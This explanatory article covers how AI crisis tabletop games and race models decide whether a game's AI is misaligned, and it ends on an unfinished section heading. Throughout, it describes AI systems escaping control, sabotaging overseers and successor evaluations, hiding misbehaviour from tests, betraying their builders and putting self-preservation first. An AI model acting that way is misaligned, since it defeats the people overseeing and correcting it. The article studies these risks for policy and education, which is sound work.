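# How AI crisis games decide whether the AI is misaligned

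## What a crisis game must settle about its AI

An AI crisis game is a tabletop exercise about the future of artificial intelligence: a facilitated game in which people play decision-makers and talk through an unfolding crisis, round by round. Players take the parts of presidents, ministers, heads of AI companies and sometimes the AI itself. The form has older relatives. Emergency teams meet informally to talk through their roles and responses, which is how the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry explains the term, and armies have used wargames since their development in Prussia in the late eighteenth century. Games about AI are far younger, but there are now a lot of them. The American research organisation RAND alone has run hundreds, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. (AGI stands for artificial general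 intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

Many AI crisis games reach a point where a very capable AI starts to act, and someone then has to know whether it pursues the goals its makers intended. The rule that settles this is the game's alignment rule. It may be written in a rulebook or exist only in the head of the person running the game.

### Who sits at the table

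The games vary in size, length and how much time each round covers. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports events with as few as three participants and as many as seventy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times at RAND. Ten to sixteen people play the US president's senior security officials, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They get two turns, about a week apart in game time. Intelligence Rising, which began at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has four to twelve players, lasts about four hours and covers two years per round, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. In the AI Futures Project's game, a half-hour round covers only a few months.

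In each round, the players usually bargain with one another first, then choose actions, some public and some secret. A company might poach a rival's engineers, or a government might tax the company, break it up or spy on it. The facilitator, who runs the game, decides what the actions achieve and narrates the results, and the next round starts from there. The early games that Avin and colleagues describe lasted four to eight turns. The facilitator sometimes used a random number generator to settle an outcome and otherwise relied on judgement. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of how the world works.

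Some games add a player who takes the role of the AI system and pursues the goals the game gives it. A capable AI with goals of its own would respond to what the humans do, and a facilitator who is already refereeing a dozen people has little attention left to plan those responses. Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people anticipate how others will act. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that experts and novices alike did badly at forecasting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took the roles and interacted did much better. But that evidence comes from people playing other people, not AI systems. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls playing the AI and concedes that a real superintelligence would probably have had better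 plans.

An AI player also needs to know what the AI is. D. Scott Phoenix tested his game The Endgame, which had a three-person AI team, on about forty people in Berkeley. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's notes on the session, reports some confusion among the testers over whether the team represented a sentient superintelligence or human criminals with a hijacked model.

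### Alignment, and why nobody can look it up

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intend, and misaligned if it pursues other goals that can conflict with them. Misalignment does not require malice or even an ordinary malfunction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy experiment in which a program was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the program competently went on collecting keys it did not need. It had learned to collect keys rather than to open boxes, and the two goals produced much the same behaviour as long as keys were scarce.

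A misaligned AI causes a crisis only if it is also capable enough. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeats that report's list of the skills that matter, which are evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. Many AI crises don't require misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse and misalignment as separate categories of risk. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. A designer can run this misuse crisis without deciding what goals FlowGPT has. Even so, the officials found they had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks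 independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to disclose.

When a game depends on the AI's goals, its designer has no figure to use for alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make a powerful AI aligned. Designers of other games can usually find a figure, or at least a defensible range, for things like how far a missile flies or how fast a virus spreads. Testing helps less than one might hope. Neural networks are effectively black boxes, as Ngo and colleagues point out, so nobody can formally verify that they will reliably behave as intended. When trainers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they also reward misbehaviour subtle enough to escape them, so one would expect a clean record from a careful misaligned system as well as from an aligned one.

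Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in loss of control, a view that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews alongside several others. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, found that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others sufficiently likely, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. A designer who sets the chance of misalignment at "one in three" on a rule card takes a position within that range. So does a designer who leaves the decision to the facilitator, though that position is harder to see. A role description can also contain the assumption. In a simulation by Contrary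 Research, the player who runs the leading AI lab starts with "an alignment problem you can't fully solve", which is a position on how difficult alignment is.

### The four choices inside a rule

Every alignment rule determines which outcomes are possible, who or what chooses among them, when the choice happens, and who learns the result.

A crisis game can classify its AI as aligned or misaligned, place it on a scale, or give it goals from a list. On a scale of ten, a seven might be an AI that follows instructions except the ones that would switch it off. A list of goals might include gaining power, staying in operation, protecting human life, or following the spec, the written document in which an AI company says how its AI should behave. One AI can have several of these goals. The choice matters most to the AI player. Adler's character was not evil, but it put its own preservation ahead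 of humanity's good if the two clashed. Under a yes-or-no rule, that character and an AI intent on extermination would both count as "misaligned", and the player would have to guess which one to play.

Most games decide whether the AI is misaligned in one of three ways. In the first, the designer writes the answer into the scenario or the facilitator decides it during play. In the second, a die roll or a randomly drawn card settles it. In the third, the players' spending on safety sets the odds, so a company that invests more runs a smaller risk. Contrary Research has an AI system act as the facilitator, so a model makes the judgement instead of a person.

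When a game decides whether its AI is misaligned determines what players can find out. If this is settled from the first round, a safety test in the second can detect misalignment. If the facilitator rolls only when the company switches the system on, earlier tests have nothing to detect and can at most change the odds. A game can also roll separately for each new system. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* proposes a rule like this, in which each new model earns its lab money and has some chance of turning out dangerous. If each model has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the probability that at least one of *n* models is misaligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five models and 65% after ten.

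The last choice is who knows whether the AI is misaligned. It could be everybody, only the facilitator, or the facilitator and the AI player, who needs to know a secret goal to pursue it. In the RAND exercise, players spend the first turn facing a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learn only in the second that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. Smith and colleagues found that the responses people favoured depended on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and that these responses were incompatible. The reveal, when players learn whether the AI was aligned, can come very late. Avin and colleagues left hidden facts for the debrief after play. One of their games ended with news that somebody had built AGI, with sources' confidence in its safety ranging from 25% to 75%.

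### One deployment under different rules

The differences are easier to see in an example. In the fourth round of an invented game, one player heads an AI company that has just trained a system better at AI research than any of its staff. A rival is perhaps three months behind. She has spent three of her ten budget points on safety, and the company's tests have found no problems. She announces that she will deploy the system throughout the company's own research.

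If the designers decide before the game that the AI is misaligned and will escape in round five, it escapes even if a player puts all ten of her points into safety, unless the facilitator departs from the script. The players' choices, such as whether to keep backups or warn the government, still affect what happens next. The designers could just as easily make the AI aligned, in which case a cautious player who waits another year gives her rival the lead and gains nothing.

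The facilitator could decide whether the AI is misaligned. Suppose a player argues that her AI is aligned because its tests were clean and she spent three points, more than her rival did. A facilitator who thinks alignment is very hard might narrate that the system has quietly begun to sabotage its overseers' work. A more hopeful facilitator at another table might hear the same argument and give her a run of scientific breakthroughs. Both may have thought carefully, but neither had to commit to a number, and a more eloquent player might have got a different answer from either of them.

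When a game uses a random draw, the AI player secretly rolls a six-sided die before the first round, and a one or a two means the AI is misaligned. The starting odds, the probability of misalignment before any player has acted, are therefore one in three. When another player announces a deployment three rounds later, it goes well if the roll was a five, but if the roll was a two, the AI player has been waiting for that announcement. The deploying player's safety points don't affect whether the AI is misaligned, though a lenient facilitator may let them improve the chance of noticing that it is.

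Finally, spending on safety can set the odds. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 60% and falls by 10 percentage points for every point spent. Three points bring it to 30%, so the AI is misaligned if a ten-sided die rolled at deployment shows a one, two or three. Six points bring it to zero, but only because the designer chose that rate. If each point lowered the chance by only 5 percentage points, three points would leave it at 45% and six at 30%, and no existing measurement shows which rate is right.

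Here is the chance that the deployed system is misaligned, for three levels of safety spending:

| Alignment rule | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer wrote "misaligned" into the scenario | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Facilitator decides | no stated odds | no stated odds | no stated odds |
| Secret die, misaligned on 1 or 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Spending, 10 percentage points each | 60% | 30% | 0% |
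| Spending, 5 percentage points each | 60% | 45% | 30% |

Designers can also mix these. A secret die roll might decide how hard alignment is in that game, so that each safety point cuts the risk by 10 percentage points on a roll of one to three and by only 2 on a roll of four to six. Our chief executive's three points then leave a risk of either 30% or 54%, which averages 42%, and she can't tell which. That is arguably closer to a real company's position than any row in the table.

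A late reveal can be added to any of these rules, and it changes the story. Suppose a game uses the spending rule and the ten-sided die comes up two, which makes the AI misaligned. If the facilitator rolls in the open, the company player's board shuts the AI down within the round, and the game turns into an argument about who pays for the damage. If the facilitator rolls behind a screen and shows only the AI player, the company player sees a system that does excellent work and, in the next round, lets it help train and test its successor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns of this sequence outside games. Misaligned AI agents could sabotage the evaluations of the next system, and the developer, unaware of the problem, would deploy that one too. The government player, who has also seen only good results, signs a contract to use the AI. The players learn of the roll only in the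 final round.

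## From 2013: Safety bought by the players

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a clear early statement of the idea that players gain safety by giving up speed. It presents a mathematical model, not a playable game, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model does not explain how precautions work, but assumes a definite chance of disaster that rises as a team takes fewer precautions.

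### A race won by skimping

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3 scores 0.9 and beats a rival with capability 1.0 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

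Precautions can lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, one point rarely makes up the difference between two teams, so they gain little by skimping on precautions. If µ is 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

The teams also dislike each other to some degree, which the model calls enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI. At *e* = 1 a rival's triumph is as bad as a catastrophe. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would actually prefer the catastrophe.)

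How much safety will the teams choose? The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team shaves a tiny amount ε off its safety:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
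- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now riskier by ε. That costs it ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. With µ = 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such rivals choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If the two rivals halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the chance falls to zero. The two bitter rivals would each do twice as well, by their own measure, if both chose full safety, but either one would do worse by choosing it alone.

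### What the teams know about each other

The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and again for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
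| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose for the average case, but a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is Δ/*e*, so the winner of a bitter race with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2. Making all capabilities public can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the third row, where skill and enmity both matter little.

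This applies directly to a game, where the designer has to decide whether all players can see the companies' capability scores. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the result to the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. When they let a higher score merely improve a team's chances, they found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost guarantees a win. When chance matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard.

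They also dropped the assumption that the losers' AI systems are harmless. If the risk depends on everybody's precautions, the race becomes more dangerous the more the losers' precautions count. This is because losers tend to be the weak teams that cut the most corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. This version looks closer to an actual crisis game, in which several companies deploy systems and a die roll can overturn a small lead.

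People also seem to race roughly as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants competed with an opponent and could choose Safe or Unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last choice and to their own position, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. The race was very simplified, but the experiment suggests that a player's safety spending in a crisis game will partly reflect who is ahead, whatever she believes about AI.

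### Misalignment as a shared cost

In the 2013 model, every team wants to win and chooses only how carefully to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models when two countries would agree to go slowly. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

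The outcome depends on whether *c* is smaller than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. For illustration, take *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.25, which makes the gain 1.5. With *c* = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 6 each instead of the 7 each they would get at the baseline pace, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* = 2, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and the countries have to trust each other enough to settle on restraint, which is better for both.

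As an alignment rule, this is all-or-nothing. If either country rushes, both bear the full cost, even if the careful country wins the race, and the cost is no higher if both rush. The cost also lumps unaligned AGI together with misuse and war between great powers, so a designer who borrowed the model would still have to decide which of these had happened. Abraham and colleagues list several of these simplifications, including the assumption that speed and risk rise together.

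They also worked out a version in rounds, which is nearer to how a tabletop exercise runs. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress: *C* each if both hold back, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

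With the illustrative numbers above and *c* = 1, holding back must earn a country at least 0.125 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI is 20% per round, and at least 0.5 more if it is 50%. Restraint is therefore likely to break down as the players come to think AGI is near, which in most crisis games means the last rounds. Countries can also threaten to punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can detect the acceleration.

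Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China, in which the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make matters worse. Root then adds risks that accumulate, including misalignment, and these could create the conditions for cooperation. Misalignment here changes what the players want to do, and unlike in a crisis game, nobody has to find out whether a particular AI was aligned.

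### Power, safety and a launch nobody announces

A playable version has to tempt players to take one more step, which the equations leave out. *Press Your Luck*, a three-part series on the forum LessWrong, takes this temptation from a familiar kind of dice game. A shared die rolls every 20 seconds, and each player can bank the running total at any time. A six wipes out the score of everyone still in. A player who only wanted the most points on average would stop at 15, because the expected loss from another roll (a one-in-six chance of losing 15) then equals the expected gain (a five-in-six chance of gaining about 3). But whoever banks the most gets a bonus of 10 points, so players stay in longer to beat each other.

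The series ends with The AI Launch Game, for four to eight players. Each runs a research organisation, corporate or academic, with a program that can improve other programs. The program has a power score and a safety score, both starting at 101, and companies also have a market score. Each turn is a year, in which a player improves one score by multiplying it by the program's power and dividing by 100. A player who works only on power goes from 101 to 103, 107 and 115 in the first three years, then reaches 986 after seven years, 947,000 after nine and about nine billion after ten.

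Each year, any program still under control may escape. The player rolls a six-sided die, adds one and compares the result with the exponent of the program's power (3 for thousands, 4 for tens of thousands, and so on). If the result is smaller, the program launches itself. This can't happen below 1,000. The chance is one in six at 9,730 and one in two at 947,000, and escape is certain at nine billion. A launched program puts all its effort into increasing its own power, and the game ends when any program passes ten billion.

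Only at this point does anybody learn whether the AI was good for humanity. One player rolls a die and adds three, and if the result is higher than the exponent of the winning program's safety score, everybody loses. The odds work out like this:

| Safety score | Chance that everybody loses |
|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 to just under 100,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million | 67% |
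| 1 million to just under 10 million | 50% |
| 10 million to just under 100 million | 33% |
| 100 million to just under 1 billion | 17% |
| 1 billion or more | 0% |

An academic player can follow a safe 15-year plan, spending seven years building power to 986, where escape is impossible, and then eight years on safety, which takes the safety score past one billion. But a rival who only builds power ends the game at the start of the twelfth year, with a safety score still at 101, and everybody loses. An impatient player can instead build power to 947,000 first. Two years of safety work then achieve as much as eight years at 986, but the program has an even chance of escaping in each of those two years.

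Secrecy makes this worse. Academic players must announce their exact safety score, while companies may announce a lower score but not a higher one. A company can therefore hide good safety work but can't fake it, though one would expect a real company to be more tempted to fake it. A player can also launch a program without declaring it. Everyone who hasn't declared a launch rolls the die each year, so rolling doesn't reveal a secret launch, and a player whose program has escaped must keep talking as though it hadn't. The other players therefore don't know whether an AI is already loose. Whether it is aligned isn't decided until the final roll, though a player who knows her own safety score knows the odds.

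A company that deliberately launches a safe program wins alone. If an academic does it, every academic who publicly agreed to the launch shares the win. According to the analysis at the end of the series, the world tends to be doomed when players disagree about whether everyone losing is better than somebody else winning. In the race model's terms, players who would rather everyone lose have an enmity above 1, the case that Armstrong and colleagues set aside. A game's designer can set the odds of disaster but can't control the players' enmity.

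### A stronger player who may not be on your side

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, proposed a game in which a person takes the AI's place. *Two AI risk related game design ideas* sketches it as a new mode for StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy one another. The post dates from May 2023 or earlier, because that month Kokotajlo (2023), in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*, recalled having fantasised "long ago" about the post's other game idea. The StarCraft mode was a proposal, with no odds attached and no record of play.

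Two to six players of similar skill start a normal match in which they can also build a Supercomputer. Pressing its button adds another player to the match, drawn from people online who are better at the game than the builder. The newcomer controls only the Supercomputer and drops out if it ever has none. An aligned newcomer wins if its creator wins, while an unaligned one wins only if everyone else loses. Only the newcomer knows whether it is aligned. The chance that it is unaligned is high by default and falls with each Alignment Research Center the builder owns when the newcomer enters.

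The newcomer needs an army to be useful, so the builder has to give it some units. Kokotajlo expected players to do this while threatening to destroy the Supercomputer at the first sign of betrayal. He expected some to skip the research centres, believing that tanks around the building would be enough. The newcomer could then build a second Supercomputer somewhere else. Withholding worker units would prevent this, but the newcomer could hardly help win the war without them, and an enemy could secretly give it some.

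A commenter on the post remarked that it is hard to simulate an adversary who is smarter than the players. This design avoids that problem, which most crisis games face, because the newcomer really is better at StarCraft. The research centres change the odds of the draw, but the builder must still judge afterwards, from behaviour alone, whether the newcomer is helping or waiting. In the Launch Game, the safety score and the dice settle the matter.

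### How hard the designer makes alignment

Kokotajlo left the numbers blank, and a designer who fills them in has to state how hard alignment is. The simplest formula, given here as an illustration, is

risk = *d* × (1 − *s*),

where *d* is alignment difficulty, measured as the chance of misalignment with no safety effort, and *s* is the share of effort that a company spends on safety. The 2013 model is the case where *d* = 1. If *d* is 0.9, a company that spends a quarter of its effort on safety cuts the risk from 90% to 67.5%. If *d* is 0.3, the same spending cuts it from 30% to 22.5%. The company in the harder world would have to spend two thirds of its effort to get the risk down to 30%, where the company in the easier world started without spending anything.

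A threshold rule works differently. Suppose the AI is aligned if the company spends at least half its effort on safety, and otherwise the risk is simply *d*:

| Share spent on safety | Linear, *d* = 0.9 | Linear, *d* = 0.3 | Threshold, *d* = 0.9 | Threshold, *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| One quarter | 67.5% | 22.5% | 90% | 30% |
| One half | 45% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
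| All | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the threshold rule, safety effort below one half has no effect, so a player who can't reach one half should put nothing into safety, and one who can should stop there. Under the linear rule, every extra point helps, which encourages players to haggle over the next one. The Launch Game combines the two rules. A safety score below 10,000 has no effect, and each tenfold increase above that removes one sixth of the risk until none is left.

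*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. Perpetual racing is sustainable when risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because the firms in this model have to hold to that pace over time and neither can see what the other has. This is in tension with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest.

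The difficulty number also changes what sensible players do. With *d* added to the 2013 race, consider two bitter rivals with µ = 1, neither of which knows its own or the other's capability. At *d* = 0.9, each team puts about 39% of its effort into safety and the risk is 55%. At *d* = 0.3, a careless AI succeeds seven times in ten, so speed helps a team more than extra precaution. Neither team puts any effort into safety, and the risk is 30%. So a facilitator who sees players neglecting safety can't infer that they are reckless, since neglect may be a sensible response to the rules.

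### What the formula takes for granted

The linear formula, *Racing to the Precipice* and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) all treat effort on safety as effort taken away from speed. In the last of these, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Its model draws on the idea of a safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an AI aligned with human values over an equivalent one that isn't. But the two kinds of work overlap. Training a chatbot to do what its user asked makes it safer in one respect and easier to sell, so the safety tax on that work is very small. Emery and colleagues point to a model by Stafford and others in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other. In the Launch Game, the link runs in one direction, since a more powerful program does safety work faster. Academic players therefore have no reason to invest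 in safety until just before power becomes dangerous, which whoever wrote the rules noticed by playing the game.

In the race model, more safety can make disaster more likely. The earlier team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3 beat its less careful rival and left the world with a 70% chance of disaster. If it raises its safety to 0.5, its score falls to 0.7 and the rival wins with 0.8. The rival's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Outside the race, the effect of safety spending depends on what the money buys. Ngo and colleagues warn that some of it may only teach the AI to hide its misbehaviour. A game could represent this by letting some safety points improve the test results without improving the AI.

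In the bottom row of the table, a company that puts everything into safety has no risk, however hard alignment is. This is true by definition in the 2013 model, where *s* = 1 means total safety. A designer who treats *s* as a share of the budget implicitly assumes that enough money solves the problem. The designer can remove that assumption by setting risk = *d* × (1 − *ks*), where *k* is the largest share of the risk that safety work can remove. With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5, a company that spends its whole budget on safety still faces a 45% risk, and one that spends a quarter faces about 79%. No budget makes deployment safe in that game, so the players must decide whether to deploy at all. It is hard to say which version is closer to the truth, but officials would learn very different things from them.

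Designers accept these assumptions because the rule makes the race playable. A player whose rival is a turn behind can feel tempted to spend one point less on safety, and can see the consequences afterwards. Kokotajlo wanted his design to embody an arms race in which rivals cut corners and underestimate the risks, and to give people memorable examples for explaining AI risk. He thought it would easily teach one lesson, that fewer newcomers would take over if research centres cost 90% less. He also conceded that the competition between players misrepresents the stakes, because almost any human victory would be far better than an unaligned AI's. A more accurate version would let all the original players win if one of them built an aligned AI, but he called that version boring. Intelligence Rising also lets players invest in safety research, but a person judges what the investment achieved.

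## From 2017: The facilitator decides

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which did not end well, according to CSER. Avin went on to develop the exercise into Intelligence Rising with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of an AI race that the institute had published in 2013, each team picked a number for its own safety, and that number was the chance that its AI succeeded. In the early role-plays, players instead announced what they were doing, and the facilitator decided how safe the resulting AI was.

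### One person's picture of the world

Before a free game, the facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to work out a role and the strategic questions that interested them. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not timid, so that about one action in ten would be something the player thought only 10% likely. Players could also add details to the world. Nobody could write a table of results in advance for such a game, so if a player started a secret safety project or bribed a rival's chief scientist, the facilitator had to decide on the spot what would follow, occasionally using a random number.

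According to CSER, these games typically ran until somebody developed what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), which changes most important parts of life in ways that people could hardly reverse, on the scale of farming or the steam engine. A free game therefore tended to stop just when the AI's goals would have begun to matter most, so whatever the facilitator announced about its safety was final.

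In the game that ended with sources 25% to 75% confident in a new AGI, the facilitator determined both technological progress and the effects of the players' actions. Three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that AGI existed, but they disagreed about whether it was safe.

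This does not settle whether the AI is misaligned. Read as odds, the sources' confidence puts the chance of disaster anywhere from 25% to 75%, so a facilitator who wanted to roll a die would first have had to pick a number from that range. It is also unclear where the range came from. The three presidents may have earned it through some agreement on safety research, or the facilitator may have thought that experts would disagree about any AGI built by 2035, which is realistic given how widely they disagree now. The game stopped there, so no president had to decide what to do about the AI.

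Avin and colleagues knew how much depended on the facilitator. They tried to keep the facilitator's understanding of the world accurate by following AI research and the literature on AI strategy. After each game, they asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

### Dice for research

A five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in late summer 2019 produced the first complete structured version. It had eight players in four pairs: the US president and defence chief, their Chinese counterparts, and the chief executive and AI lab head of both Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company. No one played the AI. The game then moved online because of the pandemic, and the designers simplified it further.

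AI research now followed a technology tree, a chart in which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. Each team had a limited stock of AI "talent" to divide among projects, and rolled one die for each unit it assigned. In the slides that introduce the game to players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a five or a six on a six-sided die is a success. The slides don't give the number of successes a project needs. If one is enough, a team succeeds 33% of the time with one unit of talent, 70% with three, and 87% with five.

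In the online version, the tree has two lanes. One is for AI that handles language and models the world, and the other is for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and last level unlocks two systems that count as RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a broad collection of specialised systems that together could do what an AGI does.

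A team can win by safely developing either system, or by getting one of its four resources (military power, influence, cyber power or money) three points ahead of the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if anybody develops a transformative technology "with insufficient safety measures".

Global stability mostly tracks harms that have little to do with alignment. As companies release products, they uncover "concerns", predefined bad consequences of AI that players can spend actions to mitigate. A company might develop automated propaganda, which adds a point to its influence, and leave governments to deal with the results. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe stability starting at 7 out of 10 and dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. They attribute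 this mainly to unmitigated concerns and to hostile acts between the United States and China.

The structured game has explicit rules for much of what the early facilitators had to improvise. CSER says this change made games more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs. Facilitators still had to judge many things, such as what counted as sufficient safety and how Congress would react if the president tried to nationalise Alphabet.

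### The roll at the end

A team that develops RTAI makes an "RTAI safety check", rolling dice to find out whether its system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean work on alignment, so a safe system here is roughly an aligned one. Several teams often reach RTAI in the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any of their systems is unsafe, the final story does not go well.

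Separate rolls make a big difference. Here is the chance that every system is safe, if each has the same odds and the rolls are independent:

| Chance that each system is safe | 1 team | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

The facilitator can affect which column applies. Several companies may reach RTAI together after a breakthrough in basic research becomes public, and the facilitator can introduce that breakthrough as an independent discovery. Doing so in the last turn may increase the number of rolls from one to three. If each roll has a 70% chance of success, this cuts the chance of a good ending from 70% to 34%, even though the assumed difficulty of alignment is the same.

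Safety research presumably improves the odds. The technology tree includes AI safety technologies, and companies that have ignored them rush to research them just before deploying. The public slides don't specify how much each technology helps, the odds for a team that has researched none, how many are sufficient, or whether the risk can reach zero. They also don't specify whether one team's safety research protects another, or who sees the roll. Players of the Launch Game can calculate the odds from the safety score, but players here know that doing too little safety research may lose the game for everyone without knowing how likely that is. Someone who asked online for the rules was told that many were still under development and known only to the developers.

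Players of one online game published accounts of it, along with the facilitator's summary, that give some idea of how a check worked in practice. The United States had led a long effort to reach an agreement that stopped most work on more capable AI and put safety research in the public domain. It also assigned all its own talent to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Alphabet then broke the agreement and openly researched AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, Alphabet should, because it had the most talent and had done the most safety research. A player on the American team remembered that Alphabet thought it was reasonably likely to win the roll that would decide whether its AGI destroyed everyone, because so many safety technologies were on the board. None of the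 accounts gives the exact odds.

Alphabet never got to that roll because its attempt to develop AGI failed. China had attacked its headquarters and servers, leaving it with one unit of talent. Under the public rules, a single die succeeds one time in three. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons but could not break China's cyber advantage. The Chinese president then chose to develop CAIS and spend years validating its safety before full deployment. According to the facilitator's summary, a roll of a ten-sided die made the system safe. The summary doesn't give the number the die had to reach.

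The public rules don't cover a government that has beaten all its rivals and has time to wait. A facilitator could recognise that this government was in a better position than a company racing to deploy and give it better odds. Perhaps that happened, but a reader can't tell whether the validation raised the chance of safety from, say, 60% to 90% or had no effect.

"Safe" meant only that the AI worked as its makers intended. China used the AI to cement communist rule over the world.

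### Forty-three games and seventeen records

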